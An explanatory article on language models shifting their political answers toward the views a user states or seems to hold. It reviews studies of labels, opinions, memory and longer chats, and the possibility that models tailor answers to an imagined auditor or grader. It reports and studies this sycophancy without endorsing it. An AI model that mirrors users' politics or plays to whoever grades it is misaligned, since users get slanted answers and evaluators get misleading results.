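# Language models that mirror the views of whoever is talking to them

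## Whose views a language model can follow

A language model mirrors a user when the substance of its answer shifts toward the views the user states or seems to hold, while the question and the evidence stay the same. Language models are programs that generate text piece by piece, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. Hundreds of millions of people use products built on them, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, sometimes to ask about politics.

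Three people ask the same model whether their country should admit fewer immigrants. One is a progressive who has mentioned volunteering for a refugee charity, another is a conservative who worries about waiting lists at the local clinic, and the third is an extremist who believes that a hidden elite is importing foreigners to replace the native population. A mirroring model tells the progressive no, citing economic growth and the duty to shelter refugees. It tells the conservative yes, citing strained public services. It also tells the extremist yes, and describes demographic change as if the plot were real, or at least a fair suspicion. Each of them probably finds the answer sensible, and none of them sees the other two answers.

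Real models do part of this. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems and randomly assigned the politics that the scripted user revealed. Two of the six, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also gave each abortion answer that took a position a stance score from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). The average score for GPT-5.5's answers ran from 8.40 for liberal users down to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. But all six systems gave a user who had expressed sympathy for the Nazi period the same condemnation of Nazism as a neutral user. Nazism is about as settled a question as politics offers. A model has more room to adjust its answer when an extremist asks about immigration, so the result does not rule out the third answer in the example.

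### How the user, the operator and the rater reach the model

The interlocutor is the person whose message the model is answering, which in a private chat is the user. Two other parties also influence the answer. The operator is the company or developer that deploys the model and sets its standing instructions. The rater is the person or program that scores the model's answers in training or testing. Anthropic's January 2026 summary of the rules it wrote for its model Claude has a similar list of parties the model should help: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. The list reasonably omits raters, since their role is to judge the model's help rather than receive it.

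A model receives what all these people write as one long text. The operator's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, usually come first. Software then adds every earlier message and reply in order, followed by the latest message, with short markers to show where each speaker's part begins and ends. It cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model generates the tokens that come next. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, states that all models of this type, chat-trained or not, "continue a sequence of tokens". At the next turn, the software adds the new reply and the new message, then feeds the whole text to the model again.

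A model has to learn a convention for which part of the text belongs to whom. The developers of PLaMo 2, a Japanese model, considered two layouts, according to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025). The first put task instructions in the system prompt and the material to work on in the user's turn. They chose the second, which put the instructions in the user's turn and treated the material as background.

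Facts about the user can also appear in the operator's part of the text. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample input from its experiments. The system prompt asks for a short commentary on a news article and describes the user as one of the "Faith and Flag Conservatives", a group from a Pew Research Center typology of American voters. The user's turn contains the article, about new air-quality standards, and a first-person complaint about what regulation does to local businesses. Commercial chatbots with a memory feature can similarly store a profile of the user and supply it with later questions. Where information appears therefore doesn't determine whose views the model is following. A model that leans right because the system prompt describes the user as a conservative is still following the user.

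The rater usually doesn't appear in the text the model is given. Raters shape a model beforehand, because developers train it to produce answers that score well. After that, the model can only pick up hints that someone is grading, such as a multiple-choice layout or a line that mentions an evaluation. This makes it easy to confuse the people who caused a habit with the people it is directed at. If raters reward agreement, training can teach a model to agree with users, and it will keep doing so when nobody is grading. This habit still counts as mirroring because the model is following the user's views, even if raters helped produce it.

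### Three kinds of deference

The way to tell whose views an answer follows is to ask what would have to change for the answer to change.

When a model mirrors its user, changing the user is enough to change its answer. If a conservative's remarks replace a progressive's, the model's recommendation on immigration reverses, even though the question, the evidence, the system prompt and any signs of grading stay the same. Anything in the input that reveals the user's views can have this effect, such as a stated opinion, a party label or an earlier message in the chat.

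Operator deference is a shift toward what the model infers the operator or its owner wants, whoever is asking. The answer stays the same when a conservative user replaces a progressive one, but it changes for every visitor when the model is moved from a refugee charity's website to that of a party that campaigns for closed borders. The definition covers both explicit instructions to take a side and guesses about what a company's owner would like to read, though most people would judge those two cases quite differently.

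Rater deference is a shift toward what the model infers its grader or examiner wants. A test for it keeps the user and the operator the same and changes only the signs of who is grading. For example, one version of the input might name a progressive institute as the grader, and another a conservative institute.

| | Only the user's views change | Only the operator changes | Only the signs of grading change |
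|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring | answer moves | answer stays | answer stays |
| Operator deference | answer stays | answer moves | answer stays |
| Rater deference | answer stays | answer stays | answer moves |
| None of these | answer stays | answer stays | answer stays |

A real model can combine these types, but some evidence suggests that the first two are separate in practice. Fu and colleagues used the system prompt to give five models a political persona. The persona changed the models' starting positions considerably, but it had limited effect on how much a user's opinion or identity then shifted their answers. Setting a model's politics this way does not by itself stop it from mirroring users.

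Suppose someone publishes a single transcript in which a conservative user asks about immigration and the model recommends reducing it. The product's owner campaigns for lower immigration. The question was worded like a survey item, with five options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and mentioned that a conservative research institute was collecting the replies. The model may have followed the user, the owner or the institute, or it may recommend cuts to everybody. The transcript fits all of these explanations equally well because it doesn't include the answers the model would have given to a different user, under a different operator or for a different institute. Timoneda makes the same point about ordinary users, who cannot notice unequal treatment because such differences exist "only across conversations, never within the same one". This problem arises in disputes over published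 answers, such as the extremist replies that xAI's model Grok posted on X in July 2025.

Even a controlled test can fail to separate two of the explanations. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models standard political questionnaires used to measure bias. With no information about the asker, all six leaned left. The researchers then asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear on 30 strongly partisan questions. In 75% of cases, the models picked the option that Democrats favour, not far below the 87% when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of replies, often because of the multiple-choice format.

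So part of that leftward lean may be an attempt to suit an imagined academic. It is unclear whether the models treat the academic as a user or an examiner, because in an audit the same person is both, and a model that follows the asker's views will give the same answers as one that tries to please the grader. Telling the models that a neutral university auditor was asking hardly changed the results, which could mean that they had assumed an auditor all along or that auditors as such make no difference to them. The models' own statements about the asker don't settle the question either. Törnberg and Schimmel treat these statements as evidence of how the models interpret a prompt, since a model's report about itself can differ from the computation that produced its answer.

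### Adaptation that is not mirroring

Much adjustment to the user is harmless, and some of it is part of an assistant's job. A question in Spanish should get an answer in Spanish. A schoolchild can get a shorter account of asylum law than a solicitor does. A model can also match the user's tone and style. None of this is mirroring as long as the claims and the recommendation would be the same for a different reader. Simplifying can be a grey area, because a model may shorten an answer by leaving out counter-arguments, and if it leaves out different ones for different people, it has changed the substance too.

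Researchers mostly accept this distinction. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts on sycophancy, the wider family of behaviours in which a model agrees with, flatters or validates someone more than the facts support. The experts rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Copying the user's communication style averaged −0.27, and giving simpler answers to users who seem less educated averaged −0.56. Presenting information selectively to support the user's stated opinion averaged +1.75.

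New evidence is another good reason for a model to change its answer. If the conservative reports that the clinic's waiting list doubled in the year a hostel for asylum seekers opened nearby, that is some evidence about the effects of immigration, though one clinic is thin support for a national policy. If the user only reports being a conservative, that is no evidence about those effects. Opinions fall somewhere in between, because a person's belief in a claim can be weak evidence for it. Ye and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Atwell and others that compares the model with a Bayesian reasoner, who revises each belief exactly as far as the evidence warrants. The proposal counts as sycophancy only the part of a shift that goes beyond what such a reasoner would make of the same information. To isolate that part, Atwell and colleagues compare the model's answers when a view comes from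 the user, from a third party or from nobody in particular. If the model shifts further for the user than for a stranger with the same view, the extra shift is due to the person. Ye and colleagues note that the baseline is a weakness of this method, since somebody has to decide what a rational reasoner would have concluded.

The expert ratings show that this line is hard to draw in practice. Experts rated abandoning a correct answer after the user pushes back as the most sycophantic behavior of all, at +2.13. Abandoning a wrong answer for the correct one after pushback averaged −0.14, barely on the non-sycophantic side. Perhaps the experts reasoned that a model that gives in to mere insistence has the same fault even when its new answer happens to be correct.

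The question has to stay fixed as well, and users often change it without meaning to. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such changes. One set of prompts kept the policy question and changed only the loaded term, from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Another set built an assumption into the question, for instance that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow. If a model's answer changes with the term, the model is reacting to very little besides a political signal. When the answer follows the assumption, the model may only be engaging with what the user brought up, and the researchers acknowledge that their results cannot fully separate these two explanations. Some questions also contain the user's views by design. For example, someone who asks which party best fits their opinions should get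 an answer that depends on those opinions.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, use the words differently. They treat mirroring as a broad category that includes people matching each other's speech and body language, and sycophancy as mirroring that is excessive. They describe a model that explains a news story from a liberal or conservative perspective to suit the reader, without openly agreeing with anyone. If the perspective changes which facts appear or what follows from them, this is also mirroring in the narrower sense. They say that deciding whether it is excessive requires a normative judgement, which measurement cannot provide.

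### How researchers have classified sycophancy

Before their survey, Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy published between 2023 and 2026 and sorted the behaviours in them along two dimensions. The first is whether the model responds to the user's position, which includes checkable claims, opinions and values, or to the user as a person, which includes emotions and traits such as intelligence. The second is whether the behaviour is explicit, such as outright agreement and praise, or implicit, such as slanted framing, omissions and a deferential tone.

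Mirroring of political views falls under opinions and values, a category that also takes in moral judgements and personal preferences. Thirty of the papers dealt with explicit deference anywhere in that category and 16 with implicit deference. The most crowded category, with 44 papers, was open agreement with a checkable mistake, which is much easier to score. Only one paper looked at implicit deference to a user's traits. (A paper could count in several categories.)

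In the survey that followed, 94.3% of the 106 experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they agreed much less about which behaviors count as sycophantic. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.184, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Averaging the ratings of all 106 gave a stable ranking (0.960), so the experts have a consistent sense of the term as a group, even though individuals differ widely. They rated deference to a user's position about equally sycophantic whether it was implicit (1.20 on average) or explicit (1.13), but they rated deference to the user as a person much less sycophantic when it was implicit (0.14) than when it was explicit (1.15). Most of these experts therefore count a political slant conveyed by what the model selects and omits as sycophancy, even if the model never states its agreement.

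The term "sycophancy" is used loosely, so benchmarks for it can produce conflicting rankings. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which challenges a model's factual answers, but the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which examines validation and framing in personal advice. Ye and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks measure different behaviours under one name.

Neither dimension of their taxonomy records whom the model defers to. The definitions they collected mostly assume it is the user. The clear exception is from a 2025 paper by Pitre and colleagues about groups of models that debate a problem, where the fault is one model copying another's answer. The focus on the user is a little odd because, as Ye and colleagues point out, dictionaries describe a sycophant as someone who insincerely praises people with power or status for personal gain. In a chat,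 the company that runs the model fits the role of the powerful party better than the user does. Yet the taxonomy has no separate category for a model that shades its answers on immigration to suit the company's owner or an examiner. If the user happens to share the owner's view, a coder working from the transcript would classify the answer as deference to the user's opinion.

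## How a stated opinion or a political label shifts the answer

A model can mirror a user after a single message. If the conservative from the opening example writes that the country should admit fewer immigrants and asks what the model thinks, the model can simply agree. If the message instead says "I'm a conservative" and asks a neutral question about immigration levels, it contains no opinion on immigration to agree with. A model that then shifts toward recommending cuts is relying on an association between conservatives and that policy.

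An opinion cue states the user's view on the issue in question, while an identity cue describes the user, for example with a party label. Unlike an opinion cue, an identity cue can suggest a view the user doesn't hold. A conservative who runs a fruit farm may want more immigrant workers, but a model that follows the label will give the typical conservative opinion.

Research on this behaviour goes back to 2022, when Perez and colleagues placed a user's self-description before political questions and found that language models tended to pick the answer that matched the user's politics. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) reuses 300 of these political questions, each of which describes a liberal or conservative user who expresses an opinion, then gives a forced choice. Because the profile and the stated opinion appear together, a model that picks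 the matching answer could be following either one. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, add that tests built on self-descriptions may confuse sycophancy with personalisation.

### An experiment that separates the two cues

Fu and colleagues started with 450 policy dilemmas, 15 for each of 30 topics in economics, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. Each sets a left-leaning position against a right-leaning one. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the dilemmas and labelled the positions. American crowd workers then judged which position was further left, and their majority verdict matched GPT-4.1's labels on 93.5% of the items. GPT-4.1 also wrote a short news item for each dilemma, with evidence for both sides. One describes the breakup of a large technology company, after which the number of startups rose by 40% and cloud services became 18% more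 expensive. Every version of a test uses the same news item.

The experiment varies only the information about the user, using two cues. The identity cue is a profile of one of nine voter types from the Pew Research Center's 2021 typology, which range from the Progressive Left to the Faith and Flag Conservatives. The opinion cue is a first-person passage that argues for one side using only the facts in the news item and gives no hint of who is writing. Each cue can be present or absent, so the 2 × 2 design has four conditions: neither cue (the baseline), identity alone, opinion alone, and both.

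Thirteen models commented on the news items in up to 200 words. Most were models that anyone can download, and none was a current flagship from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Three language models acted as judges and scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the average of their scores is its stance score. The effect of a cue is then a subtraction:

shift = stance score with the cue − stance score at the baseline

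When the Faith and Flag Conservative in the sample input described earlier complained about air-quality rules, Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, expressed concern for small businesses and families, then suggested a more balanced approach and some help for firms with their costs. The judges scored this reply +8.5, in the band for answers that explicitly put right-leaning values first, though many readers would call it mildly conservative. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for judging how extreme an answer is, and Fu and colleagues also rely on the shifts rather than the absolute values.

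The "label" in this experiment is a paragraph-long profile. The one for Faith and Flag Conservatives mentions that 75% of them favour military strength over diplomacy, which comes close to stating an opinion on some of the diplomacy dilemmas. The system prompt also tells the model that it is writing for a user with this background but must not mention it. This invites tailoring, which Batzner and colleagues warn against confusing with mirroring, and prevents the model from disclosing it. A shift in substance still counts as mirroring, but some of it may be a response to the instructions.

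### Labels and opinions move different models

The label alone shifted all 13 models toward the position associated with the group. To compare models, Fu and colleagues measured the gap between a model's position after a right-leaning cue and its position after a left-leaning one. The gap is positive if the model moves with the user and negative if it moves the other way.

| Model | Gap produced by labels | Gap produced by opinions |
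|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 15.8 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 4.6 | 10.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (Mistral) | 4.0 | 8.3 |

GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, resembled Kimi K2.5. Political labels shifted its answers a lot (14.4), while stated opinions shifted them very little. Across all 13 models, susceptibility to labels and susceptibility to opinions had a rank correlation of −0.76, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact reverses. Thirteen models are too few to establish the exact order, but the correlation is strong enough to show that a model that resists one cue won't necessarily resist the other. A test that used only stated opinions would rate Kimi K2.5 as fairly robust and miss the largest effect in the study.

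The profile was in the system prompt and the opinion was in the user's message, so their placement could have produced this pattern. Fu and colleagues checked this on 30 news items. They moved the profile into the user's message for Qwen3-32B and the opinion into the system prompt for Llama 3.3, and both effects remained statistically significant. The check was small and covered only two models, so placement may still affect the size of the shifts.

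It is harder to say how much of the opinion effect is due to the user, because the opinion passages are arguments, and models respond to arguments whoever makes them. Kaur (2025), in *Echoes of Agreement*, found that models agreed more with a political claim when the prompt argued for it and less when the prompt argued against it. The passages in Fu and colleagues' experiment add no facts to the news item, so they give a model little reason to change its conclusion, but they emphasise one fact over the other and often end with a leading question. Fu and colleagues did not include the comparison that Atwell and colleagues propose, in which the same view comes from a stranger.

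### What happens when the user reveals both

When a user states both an identity and an opinion, the model's answer shifts less than the two effects added together. Ignoring direction, the combined shift averaged between 3.8 and 7.1 points, depending on the model, while the separate shifts added up to between 6.6 and 10.5. The combined shift was usually close to the larger of the two separate shifts.

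This held even when the label and the opinion agreed. Average shifts were then 5.4 to 6.4 points, compared with 3.9 to 5.0 when they conflicted. One likely reason is that a conservative profile and a right-leaning opinion give the model much the same information. The scale may also contribute, because an answer that one cue has already moved to +8 can rise only two more points.

The scores for these combined answers are also the least certain in the study. The three judges ranked baseline answers almost identically, with pairwise correlations of at least 0.91, but the correlations fell to between 0.38 and 0.76 for shifts with both cues present. Human raters scored 100 of the combined answers, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with the judges' scores, which means the judges' scores account for about two-fifths of the variation in the human ratings. The judges' scores are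 good enough to show a general direction across hundreds of answers, but a difference of about a point between two models may not mean much.

### Whether a reader could notice the slant

The judges also checked each answer for signs of bias, and a majority vote decided each flag. A structural flag means the answer treats one position as the only defensible one. A selection flag means it leaves out one side's facts or arguments. Two other flags cover loaded framing and moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. The judges raised those two on most answers even at the baseline, perhaps because the prompt had asked for an opinion.

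Stated opinions raised the rate of structural flags from 18% to 38% and the rate of selection flags from 9% to 28%. Political labels raised these rates to 30% and 20%, and opinions and labels together raised them to 49% and 39%. Fu and colleagues conclude that an answer shaped by a label can look balanced even when its stance has clearly moved. A user who has expressed no preference on the issue also has less reason to suspect that the answer leans their way.

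The averages hide a large difference between models, however. The paper's detailed results give separate rates for each of the five policy areas, and averaging these for individual models produces the following rates of structural flags:

| | Neither cue | Label alone | Opinion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 models | 18% | 30% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| GLM-4.7 | 26% | 51% | 39% |
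| Kimi K2.5 | 44% | 59% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 28% | 64% | 36% |

A label shifted Llama 3.3's stance without any increase in structural flags, which fits the conclusion well, but the shift was fairly small. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 shifted much further, and the judges noticed one-sidedness in more than half of their answers. So the hidden slant is real, but it is less typical of the models that shift the most. The judges were also looking for bias and could see the dilemma, while an ordinary user sees only the answer.

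### Three results that complicate the picture

Kimi K2.5 moved against stated opinions. When a user argued for a right-leaning view, its answer leaned further left than at the baseline, and a left-leaning argument had the opposite effect. Fu and colleagues don't explain why. Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, tested a related model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in five-turn conversations in Portuguese, and found that it was one of the two models that mirrored users' arguments least. But it mostly took the same position whoever was arguing, and rarely opposed whichever side the user took. Claude Haiku 4.5 pushed back on both sides most often, on 21% of topics. Like mirroring, opposing the user means that two people with different politics get different answers to the same question, and that neither gets the answer the model would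 have given someone who hadn't stated a view.

Some models followed the label when it conflicted with the user's stated view. When a user from the Committed Conservatives, the second most right-wing group in the typology, expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 shifted 6.9 points to the right and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B shifted 6.8. This would be a severe form of the fruit farmer's problem, because the model responds to the label even though the user has stated their view.

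There are two reasons for caution. Kimi K2.5 tends to move away from stated opinions, so when a conservative states a left-leaning opinion, both the label and the opinion may push the model to the right. The passages may also be flawed. For the condition with both cues, GPT-4.1 wrote opinions in the voice of each voter type, including opinions that such a voter would rarely hold. The paper reproduces a supposedly right-leaning passage on family leave, in the voice of an Outsider Left voter, that makes a left-leaning argument and ends by asking whether it is time "we made real paid leave a right, not a favor". If GPT-4.1 had similar trouble writing left-leaning passages in a conservative voice, some of the models that seemed to ignore the user's opinion were actually following it. The paper reports that human raters checked the passages for invented facts and for whether the voice suited the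 persona, and the voice was clearly right in only 78.3% of ratings.

The third complication is that the most right-wing label, Faith and Flag Conservatives, produced a smaller shift to the right than Committed Conservatives in six of the 13 models. The difference was between 1.2 and 4.0 points. If models simply followed the user, the Faith and Flag label should have produced the largest shift. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash hardly moved for this group (+1). Fu and colleagues read some of these answers and noticed that the models had changed their approach. They described the news item as targeting the group and analysed it from outside, rather than speaking from the group's point of view.

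The German benchmark *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) produced a comparable result with an older model, GPT-3.5. It scores how closely a model's answers agree with each German party's positions, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. When the user claimed to be the Greens' leader in parliament, the answers scored 73 for agreement with the Greens. When the user claimed to be Alice Weidel of the far-right AfD, the answers moved to the right, but they agreed less with the AfD (55) than with the more moderate CDU/CSU and FDP (about 63 each).

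These results suggest that a model doesn't always shift its answers more for users further from the political centre, which is consistent with Timoneda's finding that users sympathetic to the Nazi period got no concessions about Nazism. The results are weaker evidence about the extremist in the opening example, because Faith and Flag Conservatives are an ordinary part of the Republican electorate and neither test included a user who believed in a plot to replace the population.

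### Giving the model a politics of its own

An operator might try to stop this by giving the model a firm political character. *GermanPartiesQA* had already distinguished prompts that describe the user ("I am") from prompts that assign the model a role ("You are"). Fu and colleagues combined the two in five of their models. They used the system prompt to assign the model the role of an Outsider Left voter, a centrist from the group Pew calls Stressed Sideliners, or a Faith and Flag Conservative, then repeated all four conditions with these roles.

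They calculated how much of the variation in stance scores went with each factor. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the assigned role accounted for 24.9% of it, the user's identity for 6.4% and the user's opinion for 5.7%. The role was also the largest of the three for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3, at a little over 20%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the user's identity accounted for more than the role (14.5% against 11.2%), and for Mistral Small the two were almost equal. Most of the remaining variation came from differences between the news items.

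The role explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far any model's answers shifted from the baseline, so a user could shift its answers about as far as before. If a refugee charity gives its chatbot a progressive character, a conservative visitor will probably get an answer further to the left than on a neutral site, but still further to the right than a progressive visitor gets. The experiment tested roles with political views, including a centrist one, but not an instruction to give every user the same answer, which might work differently.

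### Other countries and weaker cues

Fu and colleagues used only American dilemmas and voter types. The voter typology dates from 2021, so its groups may no longer match the current electorate. Two other studies tested political labels outside the United States, with much shorter descriptions of the user.

In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, Almeida and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to rate 56 pairs of opposing statements about Brazilian politics. The system prompt described the user as left-wing, as right-wing, or not at all. Every model's ratings shifted toward the user's stated politics. Without a description, nearly all the models leaned left, but most of these leaned right when the user was described as right-wing. The shifts were largest on the economy and security and smaller on democratic institutions and corruption. Model size made no clear difference. Llama 3.1 8B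 was among the models that shifted least, which fits the small effect that labels had on the larger Llama model in the American test.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, and placed a short biography of the user before each one. The biographies varied in race, gender, age, education and stated ideology. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and answers to conservatives was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B, the model with the largest gap. The other characteristics had small and inconsistent effects, so stereotypes about how older people or graduates vote influenced the answers much less than a stated ideology did. The gap for Claude Haiku 5.5 is about 15% of the available range, whereas political labels produced a gap in Kimi K2.5 of nearly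 80% of the range on Fu and colleagues' scale. These results come from different models and different tasks, and a request for an opinion piece written for a particular reader leaves far more room for tailoring than a survey question does.

A model can also pick up a user's politics without any label. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tested this in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) by storing four opinions in ChatGPT, on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programmes, then asking eight questions on other subjects in new chats. Answers for the user with Republican-style opinions mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while answers for the user with Democratic-style opinions mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. The user has stated these opinions, but they act partly like a label, since they only affect an unrelated answer if the model treats them as signs of a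 wider political identity. The study used three accounts and compared the answers mainly by reading them, so it shows a pattern of emphasis but doesn't measure how far any recommendation moved.

Timoneda tested for this kind of spillover by having users reveal their politics in conversations about abortion and then ask about gun control, which had not come up before. Of the six systems, only Grok carried its accommodation over to the new subject.

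Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that replacing a single term, such as "undocumented migrants", with a rival one reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 4.2% for closed ones. Most of the reversals among the closed models came from GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9% of its multiple-choice comparisons, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never did. Törnberg and Schimmel's audit suggests that models may even infer a user's politics from the format of a questionnaire.

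Stance scores cover only the answers a model gives, so they miss cases where it answers some users and refuses others. This hardly matters in Fu and colleagues' main test, because refusals were very rare. But in Timoneda's experiment, Claude took a position on abortion with 35% of strongly conservative users and almost no one else.

Fu and colleagues also measured only the reply to a single message. They suspect their figures are a lower bound for real use, since a model in a longer conversation can move a little closer to the user's view at each turn.

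## How mirroring develops in longer conversations

In a longer conversation, a model has more text to base its reply on, because its input includes every earlier message and reply. The user's messages make their politics easier to guess. If the model's earlier replies half-agree with the user, more agreement is a likely continuation of the text.

### Picking up views that nobody has declared

Few people start a chat by naming their political party. The conservative in the opening example could reveal theirs by complaining about the clinic, writing "illegal immigrants" and asking why the newspapers never report the problem.

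The scripted users in Timoneda's experiment never named a party or an ideology. Each made four statements about a single issue and later asked the system to place them on a scale from 0 to 10, running from conservative to liberal on most topics. All six systems put the users in the right order on abortion, climate change and Catalan independence. One message may be enough for a rough guess. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the opening messages of simulated users who had a political identity but never stated it. GPT-4o usually told liberals, centrists and conservatives apart, although it often confused a right-wing populist with a mainstream conservative.

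Such a guess can affect answers that have nothing to do with politics. When the same simulated users asked for places to eat, the most left-wing of the five characters received 39% of ChatGPT's recommendations of health-food and vegan restaurants. Equal treatment would have given each character 20%. This suggests that the model relied on a stereotype of the person, although it isn't mirroring, because a restaurant recommendation doesn't express a political view.

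Timoneda also scored the replies that the models gave before the user asked a direct question. In the abortion conversations, each of the user's four statements went further than the last. Replies were scored on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, and a reply that only acknowledged the user's view scored 5. For each step along the five-level range of users, DeepSeek's replies differed by 0.35 points after the first statement and by 1.08 after the fourth. For Mistral, the difference grew from 0.31 to 1.02. After the fourth statement, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. When the users then asked whether abortion should be legal, both models declined to take a position about three-quarters of the time, but their earlier replies had leaned toward the user.

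The other systems behaved differently. Claude stayed at the midpoint for three statements, then leaned toward strongly conservative users at the fourth (2.97), though it still argued for exceptions in cases such as rape. Gemma leaned toward strongly liberal users for three statements and returned to the middle at the fourth, while Grok argued against those users.

In the DeepSeek and Mistral results, the last reply may simply have responded to the strongest cue, because the user's statements became stronger as the conversation went on. The results therefore don't establish that the model's earlier concessions increased its later mirroring. A direct test would keep the user's messages the same and replace the model's earlier replies with neutral ones. If the final answer then moved back toward the middle, the model's own concessions had contributed to the mirroring.

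Extra turns can also reduce mirroring. On climate change, Grok gave strongly sceptical users answers that averaged 6.78, where 10 is the scientific consensus. Each time a user pressed for a direct answer, without hinting at which one, Grok's answers moved about 0.85 points back toward the consensus. But Nogueira and colleagues found that when users argued for a side over several turns, they got two to three times as much sycophancy as when they asked a direct question. The effect of extra turns seems to depend more on how the user uses them than on how many there are.

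### What memory carries into the next chat

Memory features extend mirroring beyond a single conversation. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory in chatbots, defines memory-induced sycophancy as a stored belief or trait influencing an answer that should not depend on it. It lists political stance among the things a system might store.

A stored profile keeps only some of what users say, and they have little control over which parts. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu tried to put four opinions into ChatGPT's memory. Repeating the statements up to ten times stored nothing. After eight messages discussing abortion, ChatGPT saved a paragraph describing the user as a strong supporter of abortion rights who also wanted schools to teach about real cases. Getting it to save opinions was harder on the account with Republican-style views. ChatGPT at first saved nothing from 11 messages in favour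 of gun rights. It answered 20 messages against diversity programmes with counter-arguments, and saved that opinion only after an explicit instruction to remember it. Two accounts can't establish a political asymmetry, but they show that a profile may be lopsided in ways its user never sees.

The same opinions had a stronger effect when the researchers typed them into ChatGPT's custom instructions, a box where users describe themselves. Asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT advised the Republican-style user to finish the border barriers and enforce existing immigration law. It also included border security in a list of ways to improve the world. None of the four opinions had mentioned immigration. However, these examples are single answers, and the answers to questions about recent news and science showed no such pattern.

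Condensing a conversation into a profile may itself increase mirroring. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used simulated conversations in which a user expressed a factual misconception, and compared models that had a memory system with models that received the old chat. Across three memory systems and five models, memory increased sycophancy, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from the chat. One plausible reason is that a note such as "believes the vaccine schedule is unsafe" records the user's opinion without the correction that followed it. The test concerned facts rather than political opinions, but a political profile would lose the other side of a discussion in the same way.

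### Simulated partisans talking to ChatGPT and Grok

*AI Pandering*, which appeared in March 2026, reports the largest effects in longer conversations. Bisbee and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, play users with five political identities: right-wing populist, mainstream conservative, centrist, mainstream liberal and anti-establishment progressive. Each identity came in a confrontational, a curious and a sympathetic tone, which makes 15 simulated users, and the researchers ran each of them 100 times. The users discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with Grok and with ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, a model now several generations behind OpenAI's latest.

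The main measure was agreement, as judged by the simulated user, which ended a chat with one codeword if the chatbot seemed convinced and another if it seemed impossible to convince. *AI Pandering* reports that, by this measure, the chatbots converged toward the user's initial viewpoint in 60–90% of conversations. Grok accepted the conservative positions less often than ChatGPT did, but still more than half the time.

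A second measure compared each message with its reply. Software converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the cosine similarity of two lists is close to 1 when the texts are closely related. Replies resembled the messages they answered more than messages the same character wrote about the same topic in other conversations. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a reply that rebuts a message point by point will also resemble it.

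Grok's recommendations of news sources are easier to interpret. The table sorts the sources into categories from AllSides, a company that rates the political slant of news outlets, and gives the share of recommendations in each category that went to each group of users. If users' politics had made no difference, the shares would have been about 40%, 20% and 40% in every row.

| Slant of the outlet | Two liberal users | Centrist | Two conservative users |
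|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Leans left | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| Centre | 36% | 25% | 38% |
| Leans right | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| Right | 3% | 2% | 95% |

ChatGPT also tailored its recommendations, but it suggested liberal and centrist outlets to a wider range of users, while Grok suggested Fox News more widely. Some of this may be ordinary helpfulness, since a person who has spent half an hour attacking the mainstream media probably won't read it. But if someone asks where to check a claim about an election and gets only outlets that share their opinion, their views have changed the substance of the answer.

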